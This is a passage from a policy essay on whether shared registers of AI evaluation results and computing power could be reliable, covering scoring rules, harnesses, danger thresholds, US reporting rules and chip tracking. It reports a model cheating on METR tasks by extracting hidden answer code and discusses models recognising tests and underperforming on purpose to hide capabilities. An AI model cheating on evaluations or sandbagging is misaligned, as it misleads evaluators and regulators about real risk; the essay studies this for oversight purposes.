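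Reporting duties achieve much less when nobody enforces them. Since 2007 US law has required the sponsors of many medical trials to report their results on a public register, normally within a year of finishing. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre examined more than 4,000 trials whose results were due under the law's detailed rules and found in 2020 that only 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all. Regulators could have imposed large fines but had not. The register listed the trials, so outsiders could see which results were missing. No such list exists for AI evaluations, which would make unreported results much harder to notice.

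The objection that mandatory reporting discourages testing is also sound in theory. Kolt and colleagues themselves warn that legally requiring developers to disclose test results may deter some from testing rigorously. Polinsky and Shavell showed in 2012 how this can happen with product risks. Companies have more reason to test if they are allowed to withhold bad results.

Suppose a developer's model is equally likely to be at danger level 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, the developer doesn't know which, and the regulator treats any model without a published result as a 3. If reporting is voluntary, the developer can test, publish a 1 or a 2, and hide anything else. Testing then lowers the level the regulator assigns by an average of (2 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0) ÷ 5 = 0.6, so the developer will test if that reduction is worth more than the test costs. If it must report every result, the average reduction is (2 +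 1 + 0 − 1 − 2) ÷ 5 = 0, and even a cheap test is not worth running.

The regulator can change this by treating an untested model as a level 5. Testing then improves the developer's position by two levels on average, even if the developer must report the result. A legal duty to test has a similar effect. The EU requires developers of models in its riskiest category to test them and report serious incidents, so a European developer can't lawfully avoid bad results by not testing. It can still choose weak tests, and the AI Office may find that hard to prove. California mostly requires developers to say how they test and then to test that way.

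Fear of punishment can also make people less candid about accidents, but experience in aviation is encouraging. Until 2001 Danish air traffic controllers could face penalties for mistakes they reported. A new law made reporting compulsory, kept the reports confidential and protected those who filed them. Reports rose from 15 in the year before the law to 980 in the first year after it. Because the duty and the protection began together, the figures don't show which mattered more, but they do show that people can be candid when reporting is compulsory.

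Air traffic controllers report their own mistakes to an aviation authority that wants to prevent the next collision. An AI company also has to consider investors, competitors and possible lawsuits, and it may have caused the harm by deliberately saving money on safeguards, in which case complete immunity would be hard to justify. Australia is considering a new offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model, while HeadTopics reports that companies reporting on time can expect some protection from penalties. If that protection is too weak, a company that finds a serious breach in its records may do better to stop searching. Stopping would also save money. OpenAI was spending more than 500,000 dollars a day on its own search in October, according to Information Age.

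## Would a shared register of capability evaluations be reliable?

A reporting law can bring developers' test results to one office, but officials there still have to compare them. Each score applies to one version of a model, tested with particular tools, prompts and amount of computing power, and graded by a particular scheme. Changing any of these can change the score.

### How much the conditions matter

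In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that a 50% time horizon is the time a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR caught Sol cheating more often than it had caught any other public model tested with the same software.

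| How METR treats the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given; outside the range the tasks can measure reliably |

Each rule has some justification. A model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task, but it may be able to, and finding the loophole also takes skill. Discarding the attempts seems neutral, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative.

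METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It used other scores that OpenAI had shared, along with the long-term trend, to conclude that Sol was not far beyond the state of the art. A register that held only the time horizon would have left out that evidence.

The choice of rule can also change which company seems to be ahead. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the 11.3-hour result about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours would seem to put Sol well ahead of both. The highest forecast of China's wheat stocks is about 30% above the lowest, whereas the highest of the three figures for Sol is at least 24 times the lowest, even though all three come from the same attempts.

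A model's score depends as much on the software around it as on the marking. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out, gives an unusually clean measurement of this effect, though it doesn't test for anything dangerous. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results with two harnesses, the programs that show the model each game, carry out its moves and control what it can remember. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which let it carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations.

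Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to none. In the Standard harness, it scored 17.5% on low effort and 35.2% on none, so a tester could not assume that more effort always raises the score. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000.

According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter tests what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it. A regulator would need the first to rank companies and the second to judge what a customer could do with the product. Publishing both results with clear labels did not prevent confusion. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that Sol had scored in the Standard harness.

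### A minimal register entry

An entry therefore has to record the conditions along with the score. The table sets out one possible minimum.

| Field | What a regulator gains | What a rival or attacker gains | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version, with safeguards on or off | Knows what the score applies to | For an unreleased model, news that it exists | Yes, for a released model; otherwise only with the developer's help |
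| Test and its version | Can compare models that took the same test | A target to train towards | Yes, if the test's owner confirms it |
| Harness, tools and prompting | Can tell a weak model from a weak set-up | Ways to get more out of a model | Partly, by repeating the test |
| Budget in tokens, attempts and time | Can judge whether more spending would raise the score | A rough price for an attack | Partly, by repeating the test at similar cost |
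| Scoring rule, including cheating | Can rescore results under one rule | Hints about loopholes | Only with records of the attempts |
| Score and margin of error | An estimate of the capability | The gap between companies, or which model is worth stealing | Yes, with access to both the model and the test |
| Human result on the same test | A sense of what the score means | Little | Yes, if the test's owner releases the data |
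| Who ran the test and who could block the report | A sense of how independent it was | Little | Yes, by asking the tester |
| Dates of the test and of release | How long the developer has known | The developer's pace | The release date, yes; the test date, only from internal records |
| Relevant tests not run | A list of gaps to fill | The dangers the developer has studied least | Only against a fixed list of tests |

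The human result used for comparison can change how a model's score is interpreted. ARC Prize says that people can solve every ARC-AGI-3 game, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, because the scoring also compares how many moves each player needs. A model that scores 38% seems far behind people if readers know only ARC Prize's claim, but close to the average tester if they also know OpenAI's estimate.

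METR's report on Sol shows why the entry should record who could block publication. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have stopped it from publishing conclusions based on confidential information. Governments can also hinder outside checks. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that the Trump administration had blocked American companies from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models, and lifted the block only on 11 October 2026.

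If every developer used the same test, scores would be easier to compare, but the test would also become unreliable sooner. The company Scale AI and the US government's AI testing centre created DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions, and Scale has already run about 30 leading models on it. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale's head of policy said that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, so Scale withholds the data. Keeping the questions secret protects the test but prevents outsiders from judging whether they are good.

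Rivals most want to see the score itself, and learning that the gap between them is small could make them less careful. A public register could limit this risk by publishing only a band, such as "above the expert average", while the regulator keeps the exact figure. A band also hides small score differences between test set-ups, though it would not have helped with Sol.

### The Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers

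AI companies have already tried to agree on what to disclose about biological safety evaluations. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) divides the contents of these evaluations into three levels.

- **Public:** the research question, the general field, the broad method, the type of people who took part, the models tested, example tasks, how the testers analysed the results, the main findings and the study's limitations.
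- **Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and selected researchers:** complete descriptions of how an attack might unfold, detailed methods and results, and the techniques used to improve the model's performance.
- **Private:** specific vulnerabilities, training data and private datasets, which only the developer and others who need them to reduce the risk should see.

The Forum wants to avoid both information hazards and attention hazards, in which a report alerts people to a danger they had not considered. Techniques for improving a model's performance could help someone misuse it, so the Forum puts them in the middle level. But readers also need to know the techniques to interpret the score, and many of the experts consulted wanted them to be public. As a compromise, the Forum suggests that developers could publish the hours they spent or a general description,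 such as "used tools". A general description may not be enough to interpret a score, since "used a harness" would have described both the 62.7% and the 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3.

The Forum also lets disclosure vary with the result. If a model crosses a danger threshold, researchers may publish little more than an overall risk level. If they claim that a model lacks a capability, some experts want them to be more open than usual so that others can check the claim. This makes sense for individual reports, but a register would end up with full entries for harmless models and nearly empty ones for dangerous models.

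A reader who knows this rule can also infer results from what a report omits. If a developer usually publishes example tasks and one report has none, the omission suggests a worrying result. A register could avoid revealing this by leaving the same fields blank for every model, but outsiders would then have less evidence with which to check claims that a model is safe.

For specific vulnerabilities, the Forum suggests wider sharing once the developer has fixed the problem, or after a set period such as 12 months. Twelve months is a long time, given how quickly open models have been catching up with closed ones on cyber tasks. The Forum allows trusted networks to learn sooner that a model is exploitable, but not which model or how.

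The Frontier Model Forum calls these tiers preliminary recommendations. They show what its members' experts thought reasonable in March 2025, not what the companies actually report. They would still be a useful start for a register, as would the Forum's taxonomy, which sorts biological tests by method and scientific domain.

### Reasons to report high and low

Developers want high scores to show customers. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI objected to how ARC Prize had tested GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. With the settings OpenAI uses in its own products, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

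OpenAI had a commercial interest in the higher figure, but its argument is good and applies more strongly to dangerous capabilities. A harness that discards a model's plans will understate what the model can do for a paying customer, including one planning a cyberattack.

Companies even advertise abilities that their own safety policies treat as dangers. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, noted that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a security test on which Sol scored 78.5%. Buyers who want to find flaws in their own software will see this score as a reason to choose Astra, but it may also lead a regulator to restrict the model.

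Thresholds create the pressure to report low scores. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that reaches the High level in biology or cybersecurity needs strong safeguards before release. If it reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A company would save a great deal of money if its model scored just below a threshold, and it could make that more likely by testing with few attempts, a small budget or poor prompts.

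OpenAI's conduct with Astra doesn't fit this suspicion. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the unreleased model. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave the preliminary evidence as one reason to strengthen the company's safeguards during training. OpenAI also stood to gain from the announcement, because customers and investors learned from it that a very powerful model was coming.

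Testers can also produce a low score by accident. Anthropic (2026) says on the page for its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for catastrophic risks, that some of its early evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as letting a model reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the effect on the results was probably small. In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside reviewers raised a similar concern about a later model. They estimated that the human participants in an RNA design test had two to ten times as many resources as the model they were compared with.

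Readers of the register can't tell whether a low score is deliberate or the result of careless testing, and other scores may be too high because the test set-up favoured the model. The regulator could reduce the problem by requiring developers to submit any score they use in advertising, with its set-up, alongside the score in their safety report. Developers would then need to explain any large difference between the two.

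### High and Critical, CB-1 and CB-2

Developers could declare whether a model has crossed a danger threshold instead of sharing raw scores. This would be simpler to read, but each company defines its own thresholds. The table compares OpenAI's levels for biological and chemical weapons with those in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report it published with the model.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
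|---|---|---|
| Lower level | High: gives novices meaningful help to create known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021 | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and deploy, weapons that could do catastrophic damage |
| Upper level | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a regulated or new one without human help when connected to equipment | CB-2: can stand in for the rare, world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would need to develop and deploy a new weapon |

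The lower levels are fairly similar. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) claims that an industry consensus is emerging on a core threshold. But Anthropic's definition includes deploying the weapon, while OpenAI's goes only as far as creating the threat.

The upper levels differ more. A model that could run laboratory equipment and produce a known, regulated pathogen unaided would be Critical under OpenAI's definition, but it might not reach Anthropic's CB-2, which concerns new weapons. A model that helped an ordinary expert invent something new could also be Critical without replacing a world-leading specialist. If the register listed one Critical model from OpenAI and no CB-2 model from Anthropic, a regulator could not conclude that OpenAI's was more dangerous, or add the two columns to count dangerous models.

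A company may also treat a model as having crossed a threshold without having shown that it did. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident about the CB-1 threshold. It protects Opus 5 as if the model had crossed it, because Opus 5 is broadly more capable than earlier models that Anthropic "conservatively" treated the same way. Once the protections are in place, Anthropic may discuss the exact answer in less detail, since it would change little. A register would work better with three possible answers than with two: the developer has shown the capability, has ruled it out, or can do neither.

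Answers that rule out a dangerous capability need the closest reading. Anthropic said in February 2026 that ruling out one of its thresholds for automated AI research was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It also relied largely on human judgement to conclude that Mythos 5.1 was below the CB-2 threshold. The outside reviewers agreed with that conclusion based on the public evidence, but they pointed out that fewer than ten experts may have taken part, only three of them for chemical weapons, and that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of these risks.

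The definitions also change. Anthropic revised its CB-2 threshold on 26 May 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old wording referred to helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and Anthropic calls the change a clarification. But the new wording could change the status of a model close to the threshold even if its capabilities stayed the same. OpenAI's framework, as a critic observes in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, barely specifies which tests decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

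A shared register may be more reliable for biological risks than for the risk that an AI system escapes human control. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to escape, and that companies don't make standardised claims about such risks that outsiders could verify. Researchers would need to agree on methods before a register could standardise the results.

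### Gaps that no format closes

Companies skip some tests for sensible reasons. Anthropic ran only automated biological tests on Opus 5. It held no sessions in which experts tried to get dangerous help from the model, no trials comparing people with and without access to it, and no dedicated tests for chemical weapons. It reasoned that Opus 5 was less capable in this field than Mythos 5, which it had already assessed. But Opus 5 slightly beat Mythos 5 on some of the automated tests, scoring 0.59 to 0.56 on virology questions. Anthropic says it has other evidence that Mythos 5 is stronger. If that evidence is wrong, the skipped tests might have shown it.

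A field for tests not run would at least make decisions to skip tests visible. But it can list only tests that somebody has thought of, and new combinations of AI agents and tools keep appearing. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that an AI agent using specialised biological software may have capabilities that testers would miss if they evaluated the agent and the software separately. Ten agents and 20 tools make 200 pairs, and there are more combinations to test because an agent can use several tools at once.

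A register could also miss unreleased models. Companies usually publish test results when they release a model, but by then their own staff and agents may have used it for months. The agent in the Medicare breach was internal. A register could require an entry as soon as a company starts using a model internally, and California already asks for summaries of the risks from such use. But outsiders would have trouble noticing a missing entry because they may not know the model exists.

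A model that recognises a test may also perform differently from how it would in real use, and one that deliberately does badly could make a dangerous capability look absent. Researchers have generally found that this awareness is rising and that more capable models are better at telling tests from ordinary work. Their measurements are rough, since a model can recognise a test without writing anything to reveal it. METR saw Sol reason a good deal about its test environment.

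OpenAI's framework suggests either finding a way to get a model's full performance or assuming a cautious upper limit for it. A register could record that upper limit, but choosing it takes judgement. METR found Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring, because OpenAI had caught and reported it. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. METR says that testing before release could not determine whether it had without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

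### How far the comparison with grain holds

One part of the grain problem applies almost unchanged to a register of capabilities. Its users usually want to know the most that any model can do, so the leading company's entry matters most, as China's does for maize. Suppose four developers report that their models solve 20%, 35%, 50% and 60% of the same test under the same conditions, and a fifth reports nothing. The register shows that some model can solve at least 60%. If the fifth developer's model solves 90%, more reports from the other four won't reveal it.

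A shared register could most reliably show that a model has at least a certain level of capability. A high score shows that the model did the task, provided it didn't cheat and hadn't seen the questions before, but a low score may reflect a poor test rather than a lack of ability.

The comparison with wheat stocks fails when nobody has tested a model for a capability. China has a definite quantity of wheat whether or not its government declares it, but even the company that owns an untested model doesn't know whether the model has the capability. Pressing the company to be honest or promising it confidentiality doesn't help, because it has no result to report.

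Testing doesn't settle a model's score permanently either, because the score depends on the test conditions. When USDA more than tripled its estimate of China's maize stocks in 2018, it was trying to get closer to an amount that already existed. But OpenAI tripled Sol's score by changing two settings, and both scores were correct for their conditions. A better harness might raise the score again next year, so models still in use would need regular retesting, including those that had seemed harmless.

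Security incidents are more like grain in this respect, because an intrusion has happened whether or not anyone has noticed it. CNA reports that about 400 scientists called for an international registry of incidents in October 2026.

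## Would a shared register of computing power be reliable?

Computing power is more like grain than like test scores, because chips exist whether or not their owners declare them. Chips should be easier to trace than grain, which comes from millions of farms. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and that relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. The register's operator could compare chipmakers' sales with owners' declarations, then check both against the electricity that large sites use.

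Owners still have reasons to keep much of this information private.

| Item | Why an owner might hide it | What outsiders can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Total capacity | It shows competitors how large a model the owner could train next | Rough figures for large sites |
| Chip mix | It reveals dependence on a supplier, or chips bought in breach of export controls | Little, unless a company announces it |
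| Location | It helps thieves and saboteurs, and an enemy in wartime | Most very large sites, but few small ones |
| Share used for training | It suggests that a new model is coming | Very little |
| Contracts | They show who depends on whom, and at what price | What the parties choose to announce |

The share of computing power used for training could give a government the earliest warning, because a developer has to train a dangerous model before anyone can use it, but it is also one of the hardest items to observe from outside. Total capacity is sensitive because it shows competitors roughly how far apart they are, which can make close rivals less careful.

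### The American reporting rule

The United States has made the most serious attempt to have companies declare their computing power. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) told the Commerce Department to require two kinds of report. Companies developing AI models powerful enough to threaten national security had to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results, and who held the model weights. Anyone who acquired, built or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

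In January 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a compulsory survey to companies it believed were developing such models or planning to. In September it proposed a regulation that would have required regular reporting (Federal Register, 2024).

| | Executive order, October 2023 | Proposed regulation, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | More than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10²⁶ operations; a separate survey for biological models |
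| Computing cluster | 10²⁰ operations a second, with connections above 100 gigabits a second, in a single data centre | More than 10²⁰ operations a second, with connections above 300 gigabits a second |
| Timing | "On an ongoing basis" | Every three months, covering plans for the next six |

A cluster exactly at the threshold for clusters, running at its full theoretical speed, would reach the threshold for a training run in 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days. At a more realistic 40% of that speed, it would take about a month. The two thresholds would therefore have covered many of the same companies. The bureau thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded them at the time.

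The cluster threshold is ambiguous because the proposal didn't specify whether to count operations on 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip of that period, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers and about twice as many with 8-bit numbers. The threshold is therefore about 100,000 chips by the 16-bit measure and 50,000 by the 8-bit measure. A company with 70,000 chips could have used the 16-bit measure to argue that it had nothing to report.

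The proposal would have required a company to notify the bureau of a large training run or cluster, then answer the bureau's questions within 30 days. The company would have had 14 days to correct incomplete answers. In each of the seven quarters after its notification, a company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm that. This would have made silence easier to interpret, but only for companies already on the bureau's list. A company that had never filed might have been below the threshold or breaking the rule.

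The proposal also listed the topics that the bureau's questions had to cover, all of which concerned models. Oddly, the list left out a cluster's location and total computing power, even though the order had specifically required both. The list was only a minimum, so the bureau could still have asked about them.

The bureau expected the reports to take companies about 5,000 hours a year in total. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, which is little work for firms of this size. The answers would have been confidential unless the President decided that secrecy was contrary to national defence. The US government would therefore have learned about the companies' work, but competitors and other countries would have learned nothing directly from the rule.

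In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024), writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to the use of computing thresholds. The dispute soon lost its practical importance because President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as The White House (2025) later confirmed to Congress. The regulation was still unfinished in November 2024, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents. No final version appears to have followed. The United States carried out one survey but never began the quarterly reports.

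### What has replaced it

No American rule has since provided a count of clusters. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 might have produced some of the same information for other countries. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, it would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could import, but providers could have obtained more by meeting security standards and accepting strict reporting rules. According to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), the Commerce Department began to rescind the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect.

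The department later drafted a rule that would have required American approval to export AI chips to any country. Those approvals would have left a record of the buyers. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports that the department withdrew the draft in March 2026 and that an official called it preliminary.

In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to let the government examine new models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Participation is voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the order's tasks, which include a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities but no reporting of computing clusters.

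Two European rules cover related figures, but neither produces a count of AI chips. Developers must record how much computing power they used to train a general-purpose model and give the AI Office this information if it asks. Under a separate energy law, data centres whose computing equipment needs at least 500 kilowatts must report their energy use each year, unless they serve only defence or civil protection.

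### Estimating chips from electricity

Without declarations, outsiders can start by estimating a site's chip count from its electricity supply. The original Colossus site in Memphis held about 200,000 chips and needed about 300 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip including cooling and other equipment. In September 2026 Epoch AI put its successor, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts, enough for about 630,000 chips at the same rate. Newer chips need more electricity, and at 2 kilowatts each the site could run only about 473,000.

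The power figure is itself an estimate, and Epoch AI's usual margin of error is a factor of 1.4 in either direction. Combining the two uncertainties gives a much wider range.

| Power of Colossus 2 | Chips at 1.5 kW each | Chips at 2 kW each |
|---|---|---|
| 676 megawatts | 450,000 | 338,000 |
| 946 megawatts | 631,000 | 473,000 |
| 1,324 megawatts | 883,000 | 662,000 |

The highest figure is about 2.6 times the lowest. This is a narrower range than the best estimates of some dangerous capabilities have, since METR's highest figure for GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was at least 24 times its lowest.

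The number of chips can also be a misleading measure of computing power. The original Colossus mostly used chips that do about 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers, so 631,000 of them would provide about 6.3 × 10²⁰ operations a second. Nvidia's later GB200 does about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ per chip, so 473,000 of them would provide about 1.2 × 10²¹, nearly twice the computing power with a quarter fewer chips. A register therefore needs to list the number of each type of chip, which an owner knows exactly but an outsider usually has to guess.

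A building's electricity supply puts a rough upper limit on how many chips can run at once, but the building may hold few chips or none, because its owner can install power and cooling first. The supply also doesn't show how many chips are in storage or who is using the running ones. The same chips could be used to train a new model one month and answer customers' questions the next, with no visible change outside.

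Even so, such estimates make it hard for an owner to lie about its chip count by a wide margin. If SpaceXAI declared 100,000 chips at Colossus 2, it would have to explain why it had built several times the power supply it needed. A declaration of 450,000 instead of 600,000 would be much harder to challenge.

### Rented, smuggled and scattered chips

Even honest companies could produce a wrong total when one uses another's chips. If Colossus 1, the original Colossus, still holds 200,000 chips, and both SpaceXAI as owner and Anthropic as user declare them, the register will list 400,000. If each company leaves it to the other to declare them, the register will list none.

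A register could avoid this by listing chips owned and chips used in separate columns and naming the other party to each rental. Every rented chip would then appear once in each column, and a difference between the totals would reveal a missing report. But companies would have to disclose contracts that they often keep secret. Everyone would also have to report for the same date, because short rentals would constantly change who was using which chips.

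Executive Order 14110 required a cluster's owner to report the hardware, and a company that rented the cluster for a very large training run to report the run. The order also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models, including those who rented through a foreign reseller. A company that rented a large cluster only to run finished models could still have gone unreported, although the cluster's owner would have reported the chips.

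Smuggling would introduce a different error into the register. Barnett cites a March 2026 case in which American prosecutors charged the co-founder of a technology company with diverting 2.5 billion dollars' worth of Nvidia AI chips to China. If the allegation is true and each chip, with its share of the server, cost an assumed 40,000 dollars, this one case involved 62,500 chips, nearly a third as many as in the original Colossus.

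Estimates of the number of smuggled AI chips vary widely. In 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, suggested that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand into China in 2024. Smuggled chips may still be counted in the register. If a trading company in a third country bought them legally and still lists them as its own, the world total will be right but the national figures, which governments care about most, will be wrong.

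Many small sites can also hide a large total. Twenty sites with 10,000 H100s each would hold as many chips as the original Colossus, yet each would be far below the American threshold. Each would need about 15 megawatts, which is much harder to notice than a single 300-megawatt site. Training one model on scattered chips is less efficient than training it on a single cluster, but Barnett points out that frontier companies and smaller groups keep publishing better ways to do it. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these sites but also cover universities and ordinary businesses, which would find the paperwork more burdensome than Google would.

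### Military sites and China

The plutonium register deals with military secrecy by covering only civilian material. This would work less well for chips, because a government can use identical ones for civilian and military work and switch between them quickly. If a register left out military data centres, a state could hide chips by moving them there before the reporting date, but many governments would refuse to join a register that included those centres. Barnett also expects that some states might build up hidden stocks if they thought an international ban on advanced AI was coming.

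China would have further reasons to keep its holdings private. American export controls are meant to limit its supply of advanced chips, so a full declaration would show Washington how well the controls were working and where to tighten them. It might also expose smugglers and show how much Chinese companies still depend on Nvidia. The United States already has some of this information. Barnett cites a Reuters report that the United States cleared sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to ten Chinese companies in May 2026. Such sales leave records, but American officials have no similar records to consult for Chinese-made chips.

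China has withdrawn most of its information from one public register of computing power. Since 1993 the TOP500 project has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year, using test results that owners submit voluntarily. China had more than 200 of the 500 entries in 2019 but fewer than 100 by 2024. Specialists believe it has built some of the world's fastest machines without submitting them. In 2021 the United States put seven Chinese supercomputing organisations under export restrictions. Jack Dongarra, one of the list's compilers, has linked the missing Chinese submissions to American restrictions.

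The TOP500 also shows that entries can be missing for reasons other than secrecy. Most of the largest American AI clusters aren't on the list either. Running its test ties up an expensive machine for hours, and a company that wants to sell AI gains little from a good score in scientific computing. A compulsory register based on chip counts rather than test results would at least remove this obstacle.

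### What inspectors would see

If governments didn't trust each other's declarations, they could send inspectors to count the chips. Later research on the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman identified suggests when states will accept such inspections. The researchers compared 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry them, looking at whether an observer can tell each technology's military uses from its civilian ones and how widely armies and businesses use it.

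States need more intrusive inspections when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike. These inspections are riskier for states when the technology is widely used, because inspectors may learn about many things outside the agreement. Nuclear plants need intrusive inspections because the same equipment can make reactor fuel or bomb material. But armies and businesses use nuclear technology for only a few purposes, so an inspector who sees everything in a plant learns little about a country's other forces. This helps explain why so many states accept international nuclear inspectors.

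Satellites came to have both problems during the 1970s. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and the Soviet Union wanted any ban on anti-satellite weapons to include the American Space Shuttle. Checking what a spacecraft was for would have required inspecting it closely, but the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that this could reveal too much about America's other uses of space. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed. Of the five technologies with both problems, only biotechnology led to an arms control treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections.

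Data centres seem to belong in the same group. The same chips can run a shopping assistant or help to plan an air strike, and inspectors might see the secrets of thousands of customers. The overlap between civilian and military use is growing. The Congressional Research Service reports that a memorandum Trump signed in June 2026 directs American security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff.

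A register could, however, list chips without recording what they are used for. Inspectors could count them without seeing any software, much as New START inspectors counted covered warheads. They would still learn a site's layout and the types of chip in it, but this is much less sensitive than the work done there. If governments also wanted to know what share of the chips is used for training, inspections could again expose that work. Barnett hopes that equipment attached to the chips will one day distinguish training from other work without revealing more, but it would have to resist tampering by a state, and existing designs are still prototypes.

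The evidence from the 24 technologies is also indirect. The researchers excluded components such as microprocessors, so they didn't study chips. They also studied agreements to limit weapons. A state that only has to declare its chips gains less by hiding them than one that has to give them up, so it may accept weaker checks. This advantage would disappear if governments expected the register to lead to limits.

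### The case for compulsory reporting

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the development of more advanced AI. Governments might one day want to restrain AI development, Barnett argues, and they won't be able to if they don't know where the chips are. Barnett therefore recommends that they require developers to report their stocks of hardware, their models' capabilities and any incidents, and that they protect employees who expose false reports. The United States and China could also tell each other where their major AI data centres are.

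Governments would need the information in a register even for milder policies, such as slowing development or checking that companies train certain models cautiously. A register also keeps more options open than it closes, since a government that never uses it loses little. But Barnett argues from what could happen and doesn't measure how many chips are already missing or how much a register would find. Barnett also concedes that nobody knows how much untracked hardware would be too much.

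A more practical objection is security, because a complete list of sites would be valuable to spies and saboteurs. Governments have lost sensitive databases before. The Congressional Research Service raises a similar concern about the model details that companies may give the government under the 2026 order. Storing the list in separate parts, or using cryptographic methods to calculate totals without anyone seeing the individual figures, would reduce the damage from a leak.

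Barnett's proposals for new chips are more controversial than the reporting. Chips would work only if their location was verified, and governments would discourage direct sales to small buyers, who would rent from large cloud companies instead. This would keep the chips in a few places where officials could count them. It would also give those cloud companies more power over their customers, and foreign buyers might not trust a chip that can shut itself down. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged tracking and shutdown functions in a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had either function.

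A register could begin with new chips, which Barnett considers much easier to track than those already sold. Suppose the world's stock of AI computing power doubles every year. After three years it would be eight times as large, and the register would cover seven-eighths of it even if nobody declared any old chips. The untracked eighth would still be as large as the entire stock when the register opened. It would also be more useful than before, because researchers keep finding ways to train models with less computing power. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, after three years the old chips could do what would have taken 27 times as many at the start.

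## How can sensitive information be pooled without exposing it to rivals?

Secure multi-party computation lets developers calculate how many chips they own in total without any of them revealing its own figure to anyone else. This addresses the fear that rivals will see what a participant declares, but participants have other reasons for withholding information that need other remedies.

| Reason for withholding | Remedy | What it leaves unsolved |
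|---|---|---|
| Rivals would learn the figure | Secret-shared totals | False figures, and members who compare notes |
| A rival could use the details if talks collapsed | Sealed declarations | Nobody else can use the figures until the owner opens them |
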